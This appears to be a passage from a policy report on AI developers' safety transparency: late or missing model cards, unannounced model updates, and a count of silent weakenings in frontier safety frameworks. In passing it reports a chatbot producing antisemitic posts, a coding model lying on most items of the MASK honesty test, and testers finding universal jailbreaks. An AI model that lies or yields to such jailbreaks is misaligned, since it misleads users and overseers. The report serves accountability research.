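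| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | Seoul pledge | None from xAI; an adviser said it had tested the model |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking | No specific pledge, only an expectation that the best models would have a card | Apparently, that tests of the underlying model are enough |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and previews

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google presented as its most capable model yet, still had no model card two weeks after launch. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. That October, it committed under a G7 code to report publicly on the abilities and limits of advanced systems. In Seoul, it also promised to explain what part outsiders, such as governments,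 played in assessing risk. But Google would not tell the reporters whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google said on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was coming. Two weeks later it published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that sentence from the introduction, but it still promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

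Google and its critics disagreed about when a model counts as released. Google had labelled the model a preview, so by its own schedule the full report wasn't due yet. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, asking Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a fixed timetable for reports, and name all outside testers. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) quotes Google's reply that it was meeting its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

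The lawmakers' definition fits the purpose of a safety report better than Google's schedule does, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can do it just as well with a public preview. Google's schedule still has some merit, since a preview may change before the final version and a long report could soon describe a model that nobody uses. A developer could publish a short card when access opens and the full report later. Google eventually did roughly this, three weeks late. The pledges, as critics quoted them, gave no deadline and did not define a release, so Google could plausibly maintain that it had kept them.

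The case for delaying a safety report is stronger if the preview really is closed to the public. In summer 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", then opened it to everyone about two weeks later. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber abilities "within hours" during testing before the public release. OpenAI says it dealt with them before that release. A full public report at the start of the preview could have drawn attention to weaknesses that the company was still fixing.

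### GPT-4.1 and models below the frontier

An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The company pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

This is a fair reading of the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. It fits the G7 code less well, since the relevant passage refers to advanced AI systems and has no such limit. A model that trails overall can also lead in one field. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

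The reasoning behind the exemption resembles Anthropic's case for testing Claude Opus 4.8 less because it had already assessed a stronger model. But a system card also covers safeguards, and a less capable model may have worse ones. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was lower than both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people.

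Nobody could have inferred these results from the card of a stronger model. With little extra work, OpenAI could have relied on its tests of o3 for dangerous capabilities and reported only on GPT-4.1's safeguards. Its online hub for safety scores is a partial step towards this. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company explains that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub lets it share results on an ongoing basis. Anthropic takes a broader view of which models need a report, and published a full card for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 even though it had stronger models.

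### Grok 4

xAI gave no reason at all for releasing Grok 4 without a card. Elon Musk introduced the model in an hour-long demonstration and called it "better than Ph.D. level", as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, the company's chatbot had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's team did not mention this in the demonstration.

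xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones in Seoul. It did not respond when Nolan (2025), for *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, though the facts were not in dispute.

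xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks after the launch. In it, the company names biology as the area of greatest concern. On text questions about problems in virology experiments, the version for businesses scored 60 percent and the web version 71 percent, while human experts averaged 22 percent. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, but it did not say in the card when it had switched them on. The delay mattered because, for six weeks, people outside the company did not know that xAI considered the model better than experts at such questions, or what it was doing about that.

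The late card also cannot show how safe Grok 4 was at launch, because xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers" in August. After the launch, xAI had changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) after users noticed that Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to the card, the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers and deception. Changing it could therefore have altered the results considerably.

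### GPT-5.4 Pro and higher-effort modes

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card, but released GPT-5.4 Pro, which costs far more and takes much longer to answer, without one. In a forum post titled *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

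They had found the problem during another evaluation, when they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were noticeably higher, and when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results for comparison, they found none for Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro was released in December 2025, so they estimated that a leading model for risky biology tasks had been in public use for about two months without published safety tests. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro could contribute to a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's filters still applied to it.

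The two later added a prominent correction noting that Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro in 2025, and that others had already complained about it. More importantly, Pro is probably not a separate model, as it seems to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and select the best answer. One of the two accepted that "system" would be a better word than "model". The correction weakens the headline, because OpenAI had published safety tests of what is probably the same underlying model.

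A commenter suggested that OpenAI believes that if a model is safe to release, any system that runs it repeatedly must be safe too. Whether that is true depends on how OpenAI tested the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Thinking model solves a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts, and that Pro mode makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one. Pro would then succeed about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^8). If OpenAI's testers gave the Thinking model only one attempt, they would badly underestimate Pro. If they gave it many attempts and counted the best, their results would capture most of Pro's advantage. A patient attacker could also make many attempts with the Thinking model and pick the best, without paying for Pro.

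OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 contains a sensible rule for such cases. The company tested the model's Pro mode on biology because running several attempts in parallel could raise the scores and the ordinary version was already close to the High threshold. Applying this rule to every release would limit extra testing to the areas where it could change a decision. Mahajan and the co-author could not tell whether OpenAI had followed it for GPT-5.4 Pro.

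Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a specialised coding model, soon after publishing a safety policy in August 2025, and that the release violated the policy according to the company's own documents.

### What the same developers publish now

None of the three companies still releases its main models exactly as it did in 2025. xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November 2025 and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* in April 2026. Both reuse the refusal test from Grok 4, which makes the models easier to compare.

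The next model card was also late, but only by six days. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and dated the card 14 July. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that releasing the model without a transparency report may have broken California's new law, so a delay that might have passed as a minor lapse in 2025 can now raise a legal question.

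SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model launched. The company gave Grok 4.6 its own card even though SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. Five days after the launch, the company corrected the card's results on several tests, including ones for hacking and self-harm, and recorded the corrections in a changelog. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, with what Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) describes as safety improvements.

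Model cards published on time can still be hard to compare. xAI tested Grok 4's knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry with its safeguards off, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports scores on the same multiple-choice test with the safeguards on. The biology score rose from 87 or 88 percent to 91 percent, but the true increase may have been larger because any refusals would have lowered Grok 4.5's score.

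OpenAI now covers some variants and updates by adding to existing cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and one for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. This is practical because readers can see what changed without reading a whole new card. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, compares the model's refusals and safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro.

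### Whether the tested model is the one people use

A card describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. People use a larger system, which also includes the standing instructions, the filters and the servers that run the model, and the provider can change any of these after publishing the card. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) is an audit of public documentation from 13 providers, seven of which develop models and six of which host them for others. The auditors looked for three things that would let a reader connect a published evaluation to the system in use:

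- a version name for the exact model that the developer evaluated
- an identifier for the version now answering requests, visible to anyone who uses the model through its API, the interface for other software
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow the earlier safety claims

No provider had all of them in full. An outsider therefore could not rule out from the documents that providers secretly offer less safe models than they test, though this does not mean that they do. The auditors also tested some deployed systems and found that behaviour could vary with the language of a request, over time, and between services running DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. They could not identify the component responsible, because nothing tied the systems to a particular tested version.

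Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar result in *Silent Updates*, a separate study of nine developers and seven hosting companies. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, so a lack of testing doesn't fully explain the missing link between results and model versions. OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers versions labelled by date, and the card does not specify which of these produced the scores.

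No developer offered a way to confirm that the model behind its API was the one in its report. Anthropic came closest, writing in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had tested the final released version, and customers can request that exact version. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but that score may not describe the model that customers receive.

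This is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so evaluators can check later that nothing has changed. Developers of closed models could do something similar, although the hash would have to cover the filters and instructions as well as the model. Abraham alone assigned the scores, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards, so the exact rankings deserve less weight than the features that were missing everywhere.

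### How an unannounced update makes a report outdated

Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for an undisclosed change by the provider that materially affects how a system behaves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer reports in a model's card that 1 percent of harmful requests get past its filters. Two months later, after customers complain about false alarms, it loosens a filter without disclosing the change, and 4 percent now get through. The model and its name are the same, and the card's figures were accurate when published, but a business that relies on them would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of four.

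A model's name is a poor guide to which version was tested, because many names point to whatever version is current. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months and ten releases. It documented them in its release notes, but a safety test from the first month would be weak evidence about the model served in the last. Two services can also run the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have, which may make the Azure version safer than the published tests suggest. *The name is not the model*, a forum post from 2026, describes two routes to what appeared to be the same model. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered rule that was not in the tester's instructions.

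Developers have to test a model again after updating it, however thoroughly they tested it before release. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update.

Retesting everything after every edit would be impractical, so Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require an update to the documentation. A change to a component, such as a filter or the system prompt, would require an entry in a public log. They leave the exact thresholds open. A developer could also tune a model to stay within the limits on a known set of test questions, so some of the questions would have to stay secret.

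The log seems the most useful part, because it is easy to keep and outsiders could use it to decide when to run their own tests. They may not be free to run them, however, because six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competing uses so broadly that benchmarking could be included. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also recommend legal protection for researchers who test these systems in good faith and in the public interest.

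## A count of unannounced changes in safety frameworks

Developers can revise a safety framework without announcing it, just as they can update a model. Most publish a summary of what changed, but if the summary is incomplete, readers may believe a company still makes commitments it has dropped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, compared versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that some commitments had become vaguer or weaker for no clear reason. Unless developers record what they changed and why, outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision adapts a framework or weakens it. Zhu measured how much of this information developers provide.

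### How Zhu counted changes

The study covers the same twelve developers as METR's list. Nine of its 43 framework versions are files that a developer replaced with different text under the same version label. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Their frameworks provided 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced commitments through twelve of those pairs.

A commitment here is any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether the wording is "must", "will" or "may". Zhu compared each version with the next and recorded each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated (to another document or to a set of non-binding recommendations) or added. This produced 710 records. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

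A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds them, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because Zhu treats such a list as part of the commitment, whereas a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates it.

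Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or that kind of commitment, but not what happened to it, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Zhu counts this change as partly announced because Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become half as frequent.

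### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer's account does not identify. It has two forms, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework and version 2. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partly announced ones and is 24 out of 42, or 57 percent. The lenient rate includes only the changes OpenAI did not mention and is 10 out of 42, or 24 percent. The strict rate measures how much a reader would miss by relying only on the changelog. The lenient rate is more relevant to someone who has both versions and needs only a hint from the changelog about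 where to look.

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, which contain 392 material changes. They announced 140 of the changes, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The unannounced share is 64 percent on the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 30 percent on the lenient one.

The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu leaves them out because there is no account to compare the changes with, so xAI, the developer that disclosed the least, does not affect the overall rate. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71 percent and the lenient rate 43 percent.

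### Which way the commitments moved

Zhu found material changes to 306 existing commitments. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these, or 75 percent. That percentage excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the 230 would make up about 48 percent of all material changes. Neither percentage can show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because commitments differ in importance.

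Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers mentioned the general area of a change about as often for both, but were less likely to make clear what had changed when it was a weakening.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that the people who write a changelog may know only about the changes they intended. This would explain why some changes are left out, but not why weakenings are left out more often. The second is that organisations may describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better, but does not infer a motive, since the writers may just be more interested in the new measures.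 The lenient figures make the case for the second explanation fairly weak.

### How the developers compare

The last column gives the share of materially changed existing commitments that the developer weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | Changelog | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
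| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | Announcement | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 (2025) | Changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | Announcement | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | Changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | Changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first version to second (2026) | Changelog | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
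| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | Announcement | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | None | 1 | – | – | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 34 | – | – | 63% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 9 | – | – | 25% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | – | – | 71% |

In its announcement of version 3.0, which was more than 14,000 words long, Anthropic explained at length that one company could not contain the risk alone. But it did not mention that it had stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Zhu also classes a change in version 2.0 as silent. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

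OpenAI announced its clause on competitors, the most disputed part of version 2. But none of the twelve items in its changelog covers the weakening of an older promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models.

### Google DeepMind's lost number

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework on its website, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached the threshold if it resulted in AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the wording is only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and wrote that the company had "sharpened" its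 threshold definitions.

Under Zhu's rule about examples, removing "e.g. 2x" might not be material by itself, but removing the dates is, because "historical rates" can then include years in which AI was already speeding up the work. This is the moving baseline problem again. The sentence also changed in a way that Zhu quotes but does not discuss. A model used to reach the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate research to this degree, but now it must have been used to do so. The company could therefore have a model with this ability without having crossed the threshold.

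Other edits in version 3.0 gave the company more discretion. It had previously written that it "will" update safety cases after release, and now writes that it "may" do so if necessary. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but version 3.0 refers only to an appropriate governance function. When deciding whether to deploy a model, the company may also now consider whether a competitor's public model is equally dangerous and less well protected. The announcement focused on additions, including the new threshold for manipulation and safety reviews of large-scale internal use. On the strict reading, all 17 weakenings and four of the seven strengthenings were unannounced.

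In version 3.1, by contrast, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm and recommended better protection of model weights against insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the revision a meaningful improvement but points out that the new governance section does not identify who can block a deployment.

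This was the only revision with a strict rate below half, although all six weakenings were again silent on that reading. Comparing the two texts also reveals an unannounced change that is not among Zhu's published examples. The company had promised to update the framework at least once a year, but version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises only a yearly review. The six-item changelog does not mention this change. The edit is sensible, since a review may find nothing to change, but the company could have disclosed it in one line.

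### Meta, Microsoft and Naver

Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and replaced the file in March without changing the version number. Zhu found two material edits in the replacement, one of which narrowed the framework's scope so that it no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it.

Meta published the next version in April 2026, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers loss of control over AI systems as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Meta also promises a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases, open or closed, with test results and the reasons for releasing it. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, by far the most in any revision.

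Meta also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so plainly in its changelog. The change is smaller than it sounds, because staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level under the old rule. It is still a good example of how a developer can announce an unflattering change in one sentence.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, also announced a weakening of this kind. In 2024 it aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. When it dropped this schedule in July 2026, its press release explained that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace the single criterion based on performance. (The count of Naver's new commitments is probably too high, because the 2024 version is public in English only as a summary.)

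Microsoft had the highest rates of all. Its six-item changelog did not even hint at 13 of the 21 material changes.

### xAI's revisions without an account

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the new text stated only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

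The August framework also contained a rare numerical rule. xAI would accept a model for deployment only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The June 2026 version has only general criteria for acceptable risk, without that number. The Future of Life Institute complained in July that companies' fuller frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. xAI gave no reason for dropping the rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a better measure or no longer wanted to meet this one. The rule was undemanding, since it tolerated lying in almost half of cases, and a company might have good reasons to replace it.

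### Redlines and changelogs

Prose announcements and itemized changelogs seem to inform readers about equally well. The strict rate was 70 percent for the three revisions with a prose announcement and 61 percent for the five with a changelog, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhu finds some sign that publishing more items helps, but the study gives little reason to think that a longer list is enough. Revisions with more published items tended to have a lower strict rate (a correlation of −0.58), while the length of the account correlated more weakly (−0.24). Zhu compares Microsoft, which published six items and had a strict rate of 86 percent, with OpenAI, which published twelve and had a rate of 57 percent. But OpenAI also made twice as many changes, so both companies published one item for every 3.5 changes. Across all eight revisions, the correlation between items per change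 and the strict rate is only −0.13.

A redline does much better because it shows every edit. Only Anthropic publishes redlines. By Zhu's list of version pairs, it has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu checked one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's changelog and its note on the policy page did not disclose two of the five.

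Old versions also have to remain available so that readers can check the reported changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts it, so readers cannot compare the changelog with the texts.

### How reliable the count is

A Claude model first coded all 710 records, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually. Zhu accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also did all the later reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test, was the only person who coded any of the material.

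Zhu reports agreement between coders as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On a sample of 50 records, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on its outcome (0.92 for both). Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether the developer had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

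This weakness affects the lenient rate more than the strict one. After the first reliability check, Zhu re-examined 249 disputed records and moved many from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Because the lenient rate dropped 23 points when Zhu applied the same rules again, it is best treated as a rough estimate. The models that coded the documents may also share blind spots, since they all come from one company, and that company's own policy is among the documents. Zhu has published the codes, quotations and scripts, so a team of human coders could repeat the work.

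The rate also depends on the unit of counting. A changelog entry often covers several commitments, and dividing a document into smaller commitments tends to raise the rate. When Zhu counted changes by document section instead, the strict rate was 49 percent and the lenient rate was 20 percent.

The finding that developers are quieter about weakenings rests on only eight revisions. Zhu's main statistical test treats each change as independent, which exaggerates its precision because the same people usually write the whole account of a revision. Comparing revisions is safer, and in seven of the eight, weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would show this pattern about 3.5 percent of the time (9 ÷ 256). This is suggestive, but some of the comparisons involve very few changes. OpenAI strengthened only two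 commitments, and Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened only four.

Finally, the count gives every change equal weight, so Anthropic's prominently announced removal of its promise to pause counts no more than a change to a testing schedule. A developer could disclose its most important change and still have a high silent revision rate, or have a low rate despite a serious omission. The rate measures how complete a developer's account is, but gives little indication of how much the missing changes matter.

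### Changed wording and changed practice

Weaker wording in a framework does not always mean weaker practice. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer may have learned that the original commitment was badly calibrated, or may have changed only what it discloses. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 went beyond its written rules, but a developer's practice can also fall short of its rules.

The clearest example is Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released soon after publishing its August 2025 framework. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the model scored 71.9 percent on MASK, well above the limit. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The article counters that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. Zhu's method would have found no change, because xAI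 had not changed the wording of its rule at that point.

The method can show that a company changed its promise, but not whether it kept the promise before or after the change. Knowing about the change still helps in checking compliance, because an auditor who has only the latest text will treat any silently weakened promise as the normal standard.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Laws in California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions, but not to identify every changed commitment. The rate of unannounced changes did not fall after California's law took effect in January 2026. By the strict measure, it was 60 percent for the three earlier revisions and 67 percent for the five later ones, though these are too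 few revisions to judge the law's effect.

The proposal looks practical. Such a list would contain the material changes and their direction, and Zhu's coders mostly agreed on both. They disagreed about whether vague summaries counted as announcements, but a complete list would remove the need to decide that.

A redline would not automatically satisfy the duty, although Zhu thinks it would, because it marks every edit without identifying the important ones or stating their direction. The redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 marked 15 passages, six of them purely editorial, and nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of two of the five material changes. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would mark almost the whole document. Zhu acknowledges that developers could comply in form alone by publishing a redline and leaving readers to find the changes that matter.

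A list has the opposite problem, because the developer decides what to include and may leave out a change it considers minor. Publishing both would be better, since the list would point readers to the important changes and the redline would let them check for omissions. Neither would stop a developer from writing vaguer commitments, which would give it fewer material changes to report.

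## Scoring frameworks and reports against fixed criteria

A developer could announce every change to its framework and still have a weak one. To judge the content, several groups have written their own criteria for good practice and scored companies against them. Some score only the text of the frameworks, while others look at a company's wider conduct, its promises to a government, or the detail in its system cards.

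### The 65 criteria for frameworks

The most detailed of these exercises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers the same twelve developers as METR's list. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and whether it searches for new ones
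- risk analysis: how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would show that it had gone too far
- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits

A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

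| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
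| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard, which it calls aspirational. It is more practical to compare a framework with what other AI companies already promise. A framework that adopted the best existing provision from any company on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

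This combined framework would score 75 percent in governance, against a median of 20 percent. Risk committees and internal audits are already routine in banking, so most AI companies could adopt them. In risk analysis, even the combined framework would score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. A company therefore has less excuse for a low score in governance than in risk analysis.

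The 54 percent figure probably somewhat overstates what leading developers could promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). An ambitious promise is easier to make if a company's models are unlikely to trigger it. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A framework written with help from the people who apply the criteria is likely to fit them well, though that doesn't make the score wrong.

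No developer specifies what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defines how much damage counts as severe but sets no limit on its probability. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. So when OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate in jailbreak tests in September 2026, the 2025 framework contained no figure to compare it with.

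### Scoring one criterion from the text

One criterion is whether a company involves external auditors. Ideally, fully independent experts with sufficient access would review the risks, the safeguards and the company's compliance with its framework.

Anthropic scored 75 percent for promising, in version 2.2 of its policy, to commission a roughly annual review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The promise is firm, but a reviewer who checks only procedure could approve a company whose safeguards do not work. OpenAI scored 50 percent because it provided for outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of its compliance with its framework as a whole. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it said only that it might involve outside experts. G42 scored 90 percent for promising annual external audits and outside advice on its assessments.

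External audit makes up half of the audit score, which is a fifth of the governance score, and governance is a quarter of the total. External audit therefore counts for 2.5 percent of the total (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25). Anthropic scored 75 percent on this criterion, which contributes about 1.9 of its 34 points.

The scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow clearly from the text. The difference between Anthropic's and G42's scores is harder to defend, because G42's audits also check compliance. More broadly, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a company has promised an audit and cannot tell whether its auditor has enough expertise or independence.

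By the same arithmetic, one important promise has little effect on the total. The criterion on pausing development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25 percent (0.2 × 0.65 × 0.25), and version 2.2 scored 50 percent on it. If that score alone had fallen to zero, Anthropic's total would have dropped by only 1.6 points. The most disputed change to any framework could therefore barely change the overall score, so the scores on individual criteria are more useful for finding such changes.

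Even scores on individual criteria can be too coarse. SaferAI gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI the same 50 percent score on pausing. OpenAI firmly committed to halting development at the Critical level, while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Under SaferAI's own rules, xAI's discretionary wording should have scored lower than OpenAI's firm commitment.

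### The AI Safety Index

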